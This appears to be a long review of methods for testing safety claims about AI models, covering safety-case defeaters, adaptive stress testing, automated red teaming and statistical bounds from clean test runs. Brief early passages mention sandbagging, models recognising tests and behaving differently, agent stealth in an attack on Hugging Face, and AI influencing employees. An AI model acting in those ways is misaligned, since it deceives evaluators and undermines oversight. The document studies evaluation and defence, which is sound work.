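The reviewers also judged that the test results moderately supported the claim that the model did poorly on these particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities when deployed. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. The case also gave few details of who would use the model and how they would be overseen. The reviewers recommended that developers map the system's surroundings, for example with the control diagram that STPA uses.

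Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues went back to the same safety case in August 2026. They imagined a robotics company that wanted to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5, and tried to reuse DeepMind's argument as one component of the company's own safety case. Their table lists 18 defeaters:

| Part of the case | Defeaters | Still unresolved | Example of an unresolved doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability argument from DeepMind | 11 | 11 | The model might recognise a test and change its behaviour |
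| Control of the agent | 4 | 3 | The agent might act faster than people can respond |
| Structure of the whole case | 3 | 3 | Nobody has derived the numerical safety target |

The only defeater no longer open concerned human oversight, and the team dealt with it by replacing the assumption it attacked with new controls. The result is 1|18 in Goodenough's notation, but many doubts were bound to stay open because the company is fictional and its team had not yet gathered evidence for the new controls. According to the paper, an open defeater shows where the case needs more work and doesn't mean that the case will fail. Still, many of these defeaters would be fatal to an argument that relied on inability alone, and the team plans to drop the inability branch. It also changed the decision under review from deploying the agent to paying for more controls and evidence.

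The same paper says inability arguments will probably stop working for the most capable models. It cites the stealth and situational awareness of OpenAI's agents in the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An argument about one narrow ability, such as helping with stage three of T, may last longer than an argument about stealth in general.

Stephen Barrett led the 2025 paper and both 2026 papers, and Bloomfield worked on the 2026 papers. All three use the method Bloomfield helped create, so they are not independent evidence that it works better than other ways of reviewing a safety case.

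### Whether the list of doubts is ever complete

A developer may eliminate every listed doubt and still have missed an important one. Goodenough and colleagues account for this in their method. In their keypad example, the step from "we have dealt with every design error we identified" to "the design is safe" has an undercutting defeater: the developers may not have identified every error. The table for M likewise needs a ninth doubt, that the other eight are an incomplete list, and no test of M can eliminate it.

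Goodenough and colleagues reply that people can always raise more doubts, but in practice they stop when no further doubt seems credible. The method records where people stopped, so that others can disagree. This is a good reason to write the doubts down, but it doesn't show that the developer stopped in the right place. Buhl and colleagues mention critics who think safety cases give false assurance, because adequate ones are hard to write and review. They add that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners believe they do.

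Independent reviewers make it less likely that a developer stops too early. The 2025 paper by Barrett and colleagues compares them to prosecutors, whose bias is opposite to the defence's. It cites an outside review that found a risk of accidental launch in a missile defence system. BlackBerry QNX's *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* describes an in-house version, in which the engineer who prepares the case has to argue that the product is unsafe. This is a company's account of its own practice, so it is weak evidence that the approach works.

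DeepMind listed some defeaters in its own case, and outside reviewers found more. The August team then compared the robotics case with British government guidance on insider threats and still found risks missing from it, such as an AI that influences employees or gives a malicious person access to company systems. The list grew with each new set of readers or documents, so there is little reason to think it is complete now.

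Reviewers could estimate how many doubts they have missed by working separately and comparing lists, as ecologists estimate a fish population from the overlap between two catches. If one team finds 12 doubts, another finds 10, and 8 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. If only 2 appear on both, the estimated total is 60. Teams with similar training tend to miss the same doubts, which makes the estimate too low.

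Publishing the open defeaters lets many more people look for missing ones, and shows decision-makers which risks they are accepting. DeepMind published its own, but the external reviewers complain that it neither estimated the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable. A developer can't publish everything about a hazardous task such as T. The reviewers suggest that the developer say when confidential evidence exists, explain its role in the argument, and show it to trusted outsiders where possible.

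Developers can also revise a safety case after incidents. This works well when failures are frequent and mild, but with T the first sign of a missing doubt might be a novice who has already completed the task. Monitoring has a similar weakness. Barrett and colleagues note in the 2025 paper that nobody can be confident of detecting a kind of misuse they haven't imagined. A developer can reduce the delay by stating beforehand which early signs would lead it to withdraw the claim. The external reviewers wanted DeepMind's case to include such signs, because developers are building some of the abilities that the model lacks according to the case. For M, the developer could withdraw the claim as soon as a new version answers more than a few of the 200 questions about stage three, without waiting for a novice to succeed.

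## The view that testing is a search for the worst case

A developer who works from a list of doubts can test only what somebody has thought of. Engineers who test aircraft and self-driving cars rely less on such lists. They run the system in a simulator while a program varies the conditions until something goes wrong. On this view, typical behaviour matters little, and the best test is the one most likely to make the system fail.

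### Falsification in engineering

Engineers call this kind of search falsification. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe how it works. The tester starts with a system, such as software that warns pilots of a collision, and a safety property, which is a formal statement that some bad event never happens. The tester also chooses a set of disturbances, meaning conditions to vary, such as the wind or the manoeuvres of other pilots. If x is a sequence of disturbances and f(x) is what then happens in the simulator, there are three possible tasks:

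- Falsification: find any x for which f(x) violates the property.
- Most-likely-failure analysis: among all such x, find the one with the highest probability p(x).
- Failure probability estimation: calculate the chance that an x drawn at random from p violates the property.

Here p(x) models how often each disturbance occurs in real use. Engineers build it from data or expert judgement. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) explain why likelihood matters in *Adaptive Stress Testing*. An oncoming car can always swerve across the road at the last moment, so a program that looks for any crash will find crashes that no driver could have avoided.

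When failures are rare, a program that tries disturbances at random may never find one. Engineers therefore use a robustness score, which measures how far a simulated run was from violating the property. For aircraft, the property might be that two of them never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. If h and v are the horizontal and vertical distances in feet, the score is

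**robustness = the lowest value during the flight of max(h − 500, v − 100)**

If the lowest value comes when h = 400 and v = 150, the flight scores 50, a near miss. If it comes when h = 400 and v = 80, the flight scores −20, a violation. A program can therefore use the score to check whether it is getting closer to a failure before it has found one.

The score can also fail to show progress. When h = 5,000 and v = 150, the score is 4,500, and it stays at 4,500 if the aircraft lose another 40 feet of vertical separation. Corso and colleagues note that quantities with large values can dominate the score in this way.

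### Optimisation guided by the score

Simulated annealing is one of the simplest ways to use the score:

1. Pick a sequence of disturbances x, simulate it and calculate its score c(x).
2. Change x at random to get x′, and simulate that.
3. If x′ violates the property, stop and report it.
4. Otherwise, move to x′ if its score is lower. If its score is higher, move there only with probability **exp(−β(c(x′) − c(x)))**. Then return to step 2.

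With β = 0.02, the program accepts about 37% of changes that raise the score by 50. It has to accept some changes for the worse, or it would get stuck wherever every small change raises the score. Testers usually increase β as the search goes on, so that the program accepts fewer such changes.

The program has to choose a whole sequence at once, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length. With ten options at each of 50 time steps, there are 10^50 sequences.

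### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing builds the sequence of disturbances one step at a time using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which choices earn the most reward. Lee and colleagues give the program a reward of log p(x) for each disturbance it chooses, which penalises unlikely ones. At the end of the run, the program gets a fixed bonus if the system failed, or a penalty equal to the distance by which the system avoided failure. If the bonus is large enough, the program first learns to cause a failure and then learns likelier ways to cause it.

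Lee and colleagues used an algorithm called Monte Carlo tree search, which stores the choices tried so far as a branching tree. Each simulated flight has four stages:

1. The program follows the tree from the start. At each point it either tries a new disturbance or repeats the one with the highest value of **Q + c√(ln N / n)**. Q is the average reward that followed this choice, N is the number of visits to this point, n is the number of times the program made this choice, and c is a constant.
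2. When it reaches a point outside the tree, it adds that point.
3. It finishes the flight with random disturbances.
4. It updates Q for every choice it made within the tree.

The square-root term is large for choices that the program has rarely made, so it keeps going back to them.

Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft. They searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 simulated flights for each, and found a near-collision in 18. In one of these, the aircraft crossed in altitude before a pilot had responded to the warning and came too close 36 seconds into the encounter. In some others, a pilot first steered against the warning, which pilots do not normally do.

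The 18% comes from encounters that started from dangerous positions and in which the program chose the pilots' manoeuvres, so it is not a failure rate. In one set of almost six million ordinary simulated encounters, another version of ACAS X had near-collisions in about 1.7 of every 10,000.

Lee and colleagues also built a version that runs two systems side by side and looks for cases where one fails and the other does not. This method suits the claim about M better than an ordinary search, because uplift is also a comparison. A tester could look for requests where M gives usable help with T and a search engine does not, though showing uplift would still take a trial with people.

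### Bayesian safety validation

When each test is slow or expensive, a program can learn to predict the results. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, use a surrogate, a statistical model that estimates how likely the real system is to fail on any input and how uncertain that estimate is. In each round, the program picks three inputs to test:

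- one where the surrogate is most uncertain
- one on the predicted border between safe and failing inputs
- one from inside a predicted failure region

The program runs the real system on all three and refits the surrogate to the results. All three rules favour inputs that are common in real use, though the first two do so less over time. After the last round, the program estimates the failure probability by adding up p(x) over the inputs on which the surrogate predicts failure.

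Moss and colleagues applied the method to a neural network that finds runways in camera images. They varied the angle of descent and the distance to the runway, and found 571 failures in 999 runs. They estimated the failure probability in ordinary use at 0.58%, so 999 random runs would have produced only about six failures.

The example had only two inputs, and Moss and colleagues expect that the method could handle more. But the time to fit their surrogate grows with the cube of the number of runs, so fitting it to ten times as many runs would take about a thousand times as long.

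### What changes with language models

To search for a falsifier of the claim about M, a tester could use "M never gives usable instructions for T" as the safety property. The disturbances could be the terms in the first list of candidate tests, such as wording, language and length of conversation. But language models lack much of what makes these methods work in engineering.

Changing an angle of descent by a hundredth of a degree usually gives a similar result. A prompt can't be changed by less than one token, and changing a single word can turn a refusal into an answer. A tester therefore learns less about nearby inputs from each prompt tested.

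The property also needs a grader, either a person or another model, because no instrument measures how close an answer came to being dangerous. If the grader only marks answers as usable or not, every refusal gets the same score, so the scores can't guide the search toward a violation. A finer score could count how many of ten necessary steps an answer gets right, and getting all ten right would be a violation.

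A search also tends to find the grader's mistakes. If a grader wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless answers, a program that tries 100,000 prompts will collect about 100 false alarms by chance, and probably more if it steers towards high scores.

Finally, there is no agreed p(x). Records of past conversations contain what ordinary users typed, not what someone who wants help with T will type next year. A tester can look for any failure without a p(x), but "the most likely failure" and "the failure probability" are undefined until the tester picks one. Moss and colleagues warn that both depend heavily on this choice, even for the runway detector.

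### Programs that write the tests

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Ethan Perez and colleagues, 2022) is an early example of automated red teaming. One language model wrote questions, a chatbot answered them, and a classifier flagged offensive answers. Training the question-writing model by reinforcement learning made it provoke more offensive answers, but its questions became less varied.

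A program that earns reward only for failures gains nothing by looking for a second kind once it has found one. Corso and colleagues mention a remedy from engineering, which is to include coverage in the score. For prompts, this might be

**score = failure score + λ × distance from the nearest earlier prompt**

where λ sets how much the tester values variety. The hard part is measuring distance, because two prompts with no words in common can expose the same flaw.

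*CART* (2026) describes a system that tries to test every named category of risk and spends later rounds on likely weaknesses. It balances these two goals with Thompson sampling. The program keeps a range of plausible failure rates for each option, based on the results so far. It draws a rate at random from each range and tests the option with the highest draw. An option that has failed often will usually win, but so will an untested one, because its failure rate could be anything. Under the worst-case view, the tester of M likewise has no fixed order and chooses each test where failure now seems most likely or where the least is known.

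Another way to get variety is to derive tests from a written description of the system and its use. *Context-Aware Testing* (Rauba, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues, 2024) does this for models that make predictions from tables of data, such as patient records. Other methods search the data for any subgroup on which the model does badly. If they check 1,000 subgroups at the 5% level, about 50 will look bad by chance. Context-Aware Testing instead uses a language model to generate hypotheses about where and why the predictions will fail, then checks each one against the data. For one medical dataset, the hypotheses were that predictions would be worse for elderly patients and for patients with several illnesses. The data supported the first, with a 19-percentage-point difference in accuracy, but not the second.

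Rauba and colleagues also planted flaws in one, two or three of five subgroups in simulated data. Their method missed 0%, 5% and 38% of the flaws respectively, while the best of the other methods missed 5%, 40% and 68%. The test favoured their method, because the simulated data described people by familiar features such as age, race and income, and a language model can easily guess that these matter. The method would probably do worse on a flaw that nobody would expect.

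A tester of M could likewise describe the stages of T and the likely users to a language model and ask where M might help. The answer might be that M helps more with stage three over a long conversation, which the tester could then check.

In *Who Tests the Testers?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) list failures more systematically, for AI agents that use tools such as email. A language model first lists sequences of actions that a real user might set off. It then works out how each sequence could go wrong when the agent looks something up, acts on it or checks the result, and turns each failure pattern into concrete cases with different users. In one case, an agent replied to the right email but took a payment link from a different one.

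Chen and colleagues use these cases to measure what existing benchmarks miss. They turn a benchmark's test cases into a short list of safety rules, give the rules to the agent, and count the new cases in which it still acts unsafely. A new failure counts as uncovered if the rules don't prevent it, even if it closely resembles an old one.

They generated 500 cases for each of twelve environments and tested three older models. The share of uncovered cases ranged from 5.6% to 78%. Their method found a higher share than two simpler ways of generating cases did in 31 of the 36 combinations of model and environment.

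For GPT-5, a stronger model, the share was between 6.6% and 13.4% in five environments. These lower figures are harder to interpret because the model used to judge the agents' actions has an error rate of about 8.5%.

As Chen and colleagues added cases, the share of uncovered cases rose and then levelled off. They don't claim their list is complete. The levelling off might mean that few kinds of failure remained, or that the language model could no longer generate new kinds of cases.

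### Why the worst case matters

The main argument for this view is that attackers search too. Engineers can reasonably worry less about an aircraft collision that would need very unusual wind, because nobody arranges the wind to cause one. But someone who wants M's help with T chooses the prompt. Suppose M gives usable instructions in response to one in a million of the prompts that ordinary users send. An attacker who finds one of those prompts can reuse it, and thousands of novices can copy it without searching themselves, so testers would learn almost nothing about the danger from M's average behaviour.

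The uplift claim covers every group and access condition, so a low average across them doesn't support it either. A search can't refute that claim by itself, but it can show testers which access condition to try in a trial.

A tester can also search harder than a real attacker would. A failure that takes months of computing to find may be out of a novice's reach, unless a skilled attacker finds and publishes it.

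### What a failed search leaves open

Falsification methods tend to settle on a single failure, such as the most likely or most severe, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024). An experiment by Moss and colleagues shows how this can be a drawback. They compared their three rules for choosing the next test on an artificial problem with two separate failure regions and a limit of 90 runs.

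| Rule for choosing the next test | Runs that failed | Error in the estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Where the surrogate is most uncertain | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| On the border of a predicted failure region | 41.1% | 93.7% |
| Inside a predicted failure region | 70.7% | 21.7% |
| All three rules in turn | 29.8% | 3.6% |

Testing inside predicted failure regions found the most failures, but it gave a much worse estimate than using all three rules did. A developer who reports hundreds of failures may therefore have found the same flaw hundreds of times.

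Delecki and colleagues try to avoid this by training a program to sample from the whole range of failures. In one example, a controller has to keep a pendulum upright. The pendulum never fell in 200 ordinary random runs, while 200 runs from the trained program included falls to both sides. Like the other engineering methods that use likelihood, theirs needs a p(x).

When a search finds nothing, it is hard to know why. In the other 82 encounters that Lee and colleagues searched, they could not tell whether a near-collision was impossible or the program had missed it. The result also depends on the search method. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network to choose disturbances, was more efficient than tree search and found likelier failures. A tester who had used only tree search would have underestimated how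 likely failures were. A Stanford AI Lab post on these methods lists as an open question how confident testers can be in a system's safety when a search finds no failures.

Engineers sometimes decide when to stop testing by measuring coverage, for instance from the gaps between the inputs they have tested. This doesn't work for raw prompts because there are far too many of them. Testers have to choose categories and measure coverage over those, so the result again depends on what they have thought of.

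If a search on M finds nothing after 100,000 attempts, the developer can claim only that this method, with this grader and this budget, found no usable instructions for T. The search was also adaptive, with each attempt depending on the results of earlier ones, so it counts as one trial, not 100,000.

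## The view that clean results should be counted and turned into bounds

If a failed search counts as one clean trial, we still need to know how much evidence one clean trial provides, and how much more five would provide. Statisticians in medicine and safety engineering have long studied runs of trials without a failure. On the view that draws on their work, besides reporting that no harmful output appeared, a developer should count the independent clean trials and calculate which failure rates they rule out and how much they should change anyone's belief that the model is safe.

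### The rule of three

Suppose M gives usable instructions for T with probability p each time a tester asks, and the attempts are independent. M then stays clean through n attempts with probability (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually rule out any p that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time, so the upper bound is the p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05:

**p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n**

The approximation, known as the rule of three, works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have operated on more than 30 patients without a particular complication.

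Kaur applies the exact formula to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 adversarial prompts. If none of them elicits harm, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.57%, or one in 174. The claim "M fails on at most 0.57% of such prompts" has then passed with a severity of 95%, but this doesn't mean the claim is 95% likely to be true. The bound applies only to prompts drawn in the same way as the 520.

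A correct bound can offer little reassurance. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent, a substance given to patients before a scan. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and none of the first 167 patients to receive the new one has had such a reaction. The upper bound on the new agent's rate of serious reactions is 1.8%, so it could be twelve times as dangerous as the old one. If the two were equally dangerous, there would be a 78% chance of seeing no serious reactions in 167 patients.

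The number of later uses matters too. If a test of 10,000 requests produces no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. If people then send 100 million similar requests, a failure rate at that bound would produce about 30,000 failures. Lowering the bound to one expected failure in 100 million requests would take about 300 million trials without a failure.

The same formula is more useful in a trial with people, because the uplift claim has a limit of several percentage points. If 59 novices attempt T with M's help and none completes it, the upper bound on the success rate with M is 5%. Uplift can't exceed that rate, so the claim "at most five points of uplift" passes for this group and access condition without a comparison group. This works only if the novices were a fair sample and made a real effort, and T is so hard that nobody succeeds.

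### From a clean run to a change in belief

To calculate how much a clean run should change the belief that a model is safe, a tester needs the chance that one trial elicits harm from an unsafe model (q1) and the chance that it elicits harm from a safe one (q0). Software engineers use a quantity similar to q1 called testability, which Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *Acceptance Criteria for Critical Software Based on Testability Estimates and Test Results*, define as the probability that a program fails a test if it contains a fault. The value of q0 can be above zero because scorers raise false alarms, or because "safe" allows a small rate of real harm.

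An unsafe model stays clean through n independent trials with probability (1 − q1)^n, and a safe model does so with probability (1 − q0)^n. By Bayes' theorem, the ratio of the two is the factor by which a clean run changes the odds that the model is unsafe:

**odds after = odds before × [(1 − q1)/(1 − q0)]^n**

Suppose an unsafe model gives harmful output on 0.1% of prompts and a safe one on 0.05%. After 520 clean prompts, the likelihood ratio of unsafe to safe is 0.77. Someone who began with even odds should lower the probability that M is unsafe from 50% to 44%, which hardly justifies running the test. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.07 and the probability falls to about 7%. A test of 520 prompts is therefore nearly useless unless the failures are fairly common.

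### Kaur's evidential ceiling

In July 2026 Kaur used this ratio to define the evidential ceiling of a test, the largest factor by which one result could change the odds within a fixed testing budget. For a passive benchmark, meaning a fixed set of prompts, the ceiling on evidence of safety is the ratio for a clean run that uses the whole budget. A developer can calculate this ceiling before running any tests.

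Kaur counts a model as safe if its harm rate is half that of the unsafe model, since safety reports often claim a 50% reduction. Testing a claim that a model never produces harm requires a different comparison, in which the safe model never produces harm and the scorer never raises a false alarm. The table gives the number of clean prompts needed under each definition to cut the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of ten.

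| Harm rate of the unsafe model | Safe model has half that rate (Kaur) | Safe model never fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 458 | 230 |
| 0.1% | 4,602 | 2,302 |
| 0.01% | 46,049 | 23,025 |
| 0.001% | 460,514 | 230,258 |

Kaur's paper is a single-author preprint from the research lab of the security company APIsec. But the mathematics is elementary, as Kaur admits, and the sample sizes are right. At a harm rate of 1%, for example, ln 0.1 divided by ln(0.99/0.995) is 457.1, which rounds up to 458.

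Whether a factor of ten is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. If a regulator thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and starts from even odds that the model is unsafe, the clean run has to cut those odds by a factor of 100. That takes 915 prompts at a harm rate of 1% and 92,097 at 0.01%. The eight published test suites that Kaur examined contain between 250 and 2,100 items.

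With a budget of 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't halve the odds if the unsafe model's harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that developers who suspect such a low rate should stop building larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence. The formula doesn't show that any real category of harm is this rare, nor does Kaur claim it does. The budget is also an assumption. A million independent prompts would cut the odds by a factor of about 150 at a rate of 1 in 100,000. A program can send a million prompts, but writing that many independent ones and scoring them reliably is much harder.

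A more sensitive scorer is another way around the ceiling. If the scorer also flags answers that give partial help with T, an unsafe model will fail more often, so fewer clean trials are enough. A clean result then supports the stronger claim that M gives no partial help either. The gain disappears if safe models also give harmless fragments that the scorer flags, because q0 then rises along with q1.

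Kaur concludes that when harm is common enough, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single observed failure, but both can be evidence that the model is safe. At a harm rate of 1% and 520 prompts, the clean result carries 3.8 bits of evidence and the single failure 2.8, where one bit is a factor of two in the odds. An unsafe model would be expected to fail about five times in 520 prompts, and a safe one between two and three times, so a single failure is evidence that the model is safe. Kaur mentions this, though not in the abstract. A single failure counts against the model but is weaker evidence than a clean result only at harm rates between about 0.13% and 0.27%. The comparison doesn't matter for a claim that harm never occurs, because one reproduced failure refutes it whatever the harm rate.

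### Discrimination and the size of a trial

The strength of a clean result depends on the gap between q1 and q0. Discrimination measures this gap in bits per clean trial:

**discrimination = |log₂[(1 − q1)/(1 − q0)]|**

Kaur illustrates it with invented rates:

| Test | q1 | q0 | Bits per clean trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt from a passive benchmark | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.0007 |
| One adaptive campaign that separates unsafe from safe models well | 90% | 10% | 3.17 |
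| One adaptive campaign that succeeds against nearly everything | 90% | 85% | 0.58 |

One clean result from the better campaign provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts. The other campaign breaks unsafe models just as often, but it also breaks most safe ones, so a clean result from it is mostly luck. Kaur's caption puts the gap between the two campaigns at two orders of magnitude, but the paper's figures give a factor of about five per campaign. The attack success rates that red teams usually publish can't reveal this gap because they give only one of the two numbers needed, q1 and q0. A tester can estimate q1 by running the test on a positive control, a model known to have the flaw. Estimating q0 requires a model known to be safe, which is harder to find.

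On this view, a tester derives candidate tests by deciding what counts as one trial, what counts as a failure and which failure rate would be unacceptable, then ranks them by the bits a clean result would provide per dollar or day. The better campaign should come before the benchmark if it costs as much as 1,000 prompts, but after it if it costs as much as 10,000. Errors in the estimates of q1 and q0 can make the ranking wrong.

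A whole adaptive campaign counts as one trial because its messages aren't independent. If an expert starts with a wrong idea about where M is weak, a hundred messages may all fail for the same reason. A second trial starts again with a different operator or random seed and uses nothing from the first. Kaur thinks developers are most likely to misuse the method in their own favour by counting the messages separately.

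Even repeated campaigns may be less independent than they look. In Kaur's formula, five clean results from the better campaign cut the odds of an unsafe model by a factor of about 59,000, assuming each campaign has an independent 90% chance of breaking an unsafe model. Suppose instead that the method always finds nine flaws out of ten and never finds the tenth. It still breaks unsafe models 90% of the time on average, but an unsafe model then has a 10% chance of surviving five campaigns, the same as its chance of surviving one. If the campaigns were independent, that chance would be one in 100,000.

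Prompts in a benchmark can also depend on one another, because authors often write many versions of the same request. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

**effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]**

Here m is the average number of prompts in a family of similar prompts, and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. If AdvBench's 520 prompts came in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, they would be equivalent to about 153 independent prompts, and the upper bound would rise from 0.57% to roughly 2%. If every prompt in a family always gave the same result, the effective sample size would be the number of families. Kaur treats the correction as an approximation and recommends a statistical model of the families for exact bounds.

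Developers rarely publish the data readers need to make this correction. For Claude 2, Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts had produced a response worse than a standard refusal. This gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that can produce such a response. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many of those were harmful, which is the number that matters to users because they receive individual responses.

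### Stopping early and testing many capabilities

A tester who checks the results after every trial and stops when they look good will be wrong more often than the error rate chosen for a single check. Sequential tests account for this. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) applies them to claims that a model can't do something. The tester sets a threshold rate and checks whether the evidence is strong enough to conclude that the model's true rate is below it.

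They use the sequential probability ratio test, a procedure from the 1940s. The tester keeps a running ratio of how well the results fit an unsafe model to how well they fit a safe one. Each clean trial multiplies the ratio by (1 − q1)/(1 − q0), and each failure multiplies it by q1/q0. Testing stops when the ratio drops below a lower limit, which favours "safe", or rises above an upper limit, which favours "unsafe".

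With q1 = 1%, q0 = 0.5% and a 5% chance of error in each direction, the lower limit is 1/19, and a run without failures reaches it after 585 trials. Each failure doubles the ratio, so offsetting one takes another 138 clean trials. A plan that fixes the number of trials in advance needs about 3,100 for the same error rates.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report a saving of up to 40% on average when the capability is truly absent. How much a developer saves depends on the original plan. If the plan was to send 299 requests, enough to rule out a 1% failure rate, and reject M at the first failure, a clean run still has to reach 299. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) notes that the repeated checks take some extra computing, but usually less than the tester saves by stopping early.

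Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also correct for testing many capabilities at once. Suppose a developer tests M for 20 dangerous capabilities and accepts a 5% chance of missing each one. If M had all 20 at the threshold rate, it would have a 64% chance of passing at least one test. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% among the 20 tests, giving each a 0.25% chance of a miss. At a threshold of 1%, each test then needs 597 clean trials instead of 299. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tools to published evaluations and found that several well-known reports that a capability was absent had too few trials for the thresholds that the accompanying policy claims implied.

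### How much belief in "never" to start with

Bounds and ratios both leave out how likely the claim was before the test. Suppose a developer gives a 1% prior probability to the claim that M never provides usable instructions for T, and then runs 999 trials, all clean. The probability the developer should now give the claim depends almost entirely on how often they would expect M to provide such instructions if the claim were false.

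If every failure rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely in that case, the average chance of 999 clean trials is 1/1,000. Belief in "never" rises to

**0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 91%**

If M would instead fail once in 100,000 trials, it would get through 999 trials without failing 99% of the time, so after a clean result the belief that M never fails stays close to 1%. The table adds a case in between and assumes that later uses resemble the trials.

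| Failure rate if "never" is false | Belief in "never" after 999 clean trials | Chance that the next 999 are clean | Chance of no failure in 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything from 0 to 1, equally likely | 91% | 95% | 91% |
| 0.24% | 10% | 18% | 10% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 99% | 1% |

In the last row, the developer can be nearly sure both that the next 999 trials will also be clean and that M will eventually fail. A million clean trials would raise belief in "never" to 99.6%. But if the alternative were a failure rate of one in a billion, a million clean trials would barely change that belief.

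The first row gives the most reassuring belief in "never", even though it looks like the cautious choice, because it allows for models that fail half the time or more, and clean trials quickly eliminate those models. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) warn in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* that a pessimistic assumption about how often faulty software fails can lead to an optimistic conclusion once the software has passed a few tests.

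Winkler and colleagues found a similar problem with the contrast agent, where the upper bound on the reaction rate depends heavily on the prior. Statisticians who want to assume as little as possible can choose from several standard priors, and in most problems the choice hardly matters. But with no reactions in 167 patients, one standard prior gives an upper bound of 1.8% and another gives about 1.1%, while more extreme versions bring the bound arbitrarily close to zero. A prior based on the old agent's known risk gives 0.11%.

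They recommend stating honestly what is known instead of trying to be conservative. One of them, James Smith, had a personal reason. His newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder after about 13,000 correct negative results. The rule of three puts the test's false-positive rate at no more than 3 in 13,000. If doctors used that upper limit as the rate, they would put the chance that she had the disorder below 2%. A prior based on what experts knew about the test gave 5.3%. A developer could make the same mistake with a scorer that has never raised a false alarm, because assuming the highest false-alarm rate that the record allows makes the first real alarm easier to dismiss.

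In Strigini and Povyakalo's method, the developer states only the probability that the software never fails, instead of choosing a whole distribution. A formula then finds the failure rate that, after a clean run, gives the lowest chance that a second run of the same length will also be clean. If the developer's starting probability is 50%, that chance is at least 83%. The guaranteed minimum is 97% for a starting probability of 90%, but only 18% for 1%. The 0.24% in the table is the failure rate that produces the 18% worst case after 999 trials. The guarantee applies only to the chance of a clean second run. The 10% belief in "never" from the same row is not a worst case, since the row below it gives 1%.

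### Carnap, Jeffreys and Hintikka on universal laws

Philosophers have argued for a century about whether a universal claim can have a probability above zero before there is any evidence. In the eighteenth century, Pierre-Simon Laplace treated every possible failure rate as equally likely. On his assumption, 999 clean trials give a 99.9% chance that the next one will be clean. But the chance that the next 100 million will all be clean is only about 1 in 100,000, and the chance that no trial will ever fail is zero, because a failure rate of zero is a single point in a continuous range.

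Rudolf Carnap, who tried to build a logic of induction, accepted a result of this kind: in his main systems, a law about infinitely many cases keeps a probability of zero however many cases agree with it. He argued that people rarely need the law itself and can act on the probability that the next case will fit it. This is reasonable for a user about to send M one request, but it doesn't help a developer who expects 100 million requests.

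Harold Jeffreys, a geophysicist and statistician, thought that a theory of probability has to allow confidence in general laws, because scientists do become confident in them. He gave simple laws a positive probability from the start, and the 1% in the table follows his approach. Jaakko Hintikka later built systems of inductive logic in which universal statements can start with a probability above zero and approach certainty as favourable cases accumulate.

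Jeffreys and Hintikka showed how evidence can support a claim that something never happens, but they didn't show what starting probability a particular claim should have. A law of physics may deserve a higher starting probability because it is simple, but that reason doesn't obviously extend to claims about a language model with billions of parameters.

### The probability that software is perfect

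Safety engineers need this starting probability for practical reasons. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, consider a critical system in a million cars that each make 300 trips a year for ten years. Even if the software failed only once in a billion trips, the chance of completing all three billion trips without a failure would be only 5%. Nobody could test the software long enough to demonstrate a much lower failure rate. But if an engineer could justify a 90% probability that the software has no dangerous fault, the chance of no failures would be at least 90% over any number of trips.

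Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, call software perfect if it will never fail in a way that matters for safety. Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that it was perfect. The backup is much simpler and doesn't depend on software, so that claim might have been possible for it.

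Suppose the complex system fails on one demand in 1,000 and the simple one has a 1% chance of being imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby show that, if these two probabilities are known, the chance that both systems fail on a given demand is at most their product, 1 in 100,000. This holds even if the simple system, when imperfect, fails every time the complex one does. They add another 1 in 100,000 for faults that both systems might share, such as a mistake in the requirements. They consider probabilities of imperfection between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible for simple, carefully checked software, but admit that engineers have no experience in assessing them.

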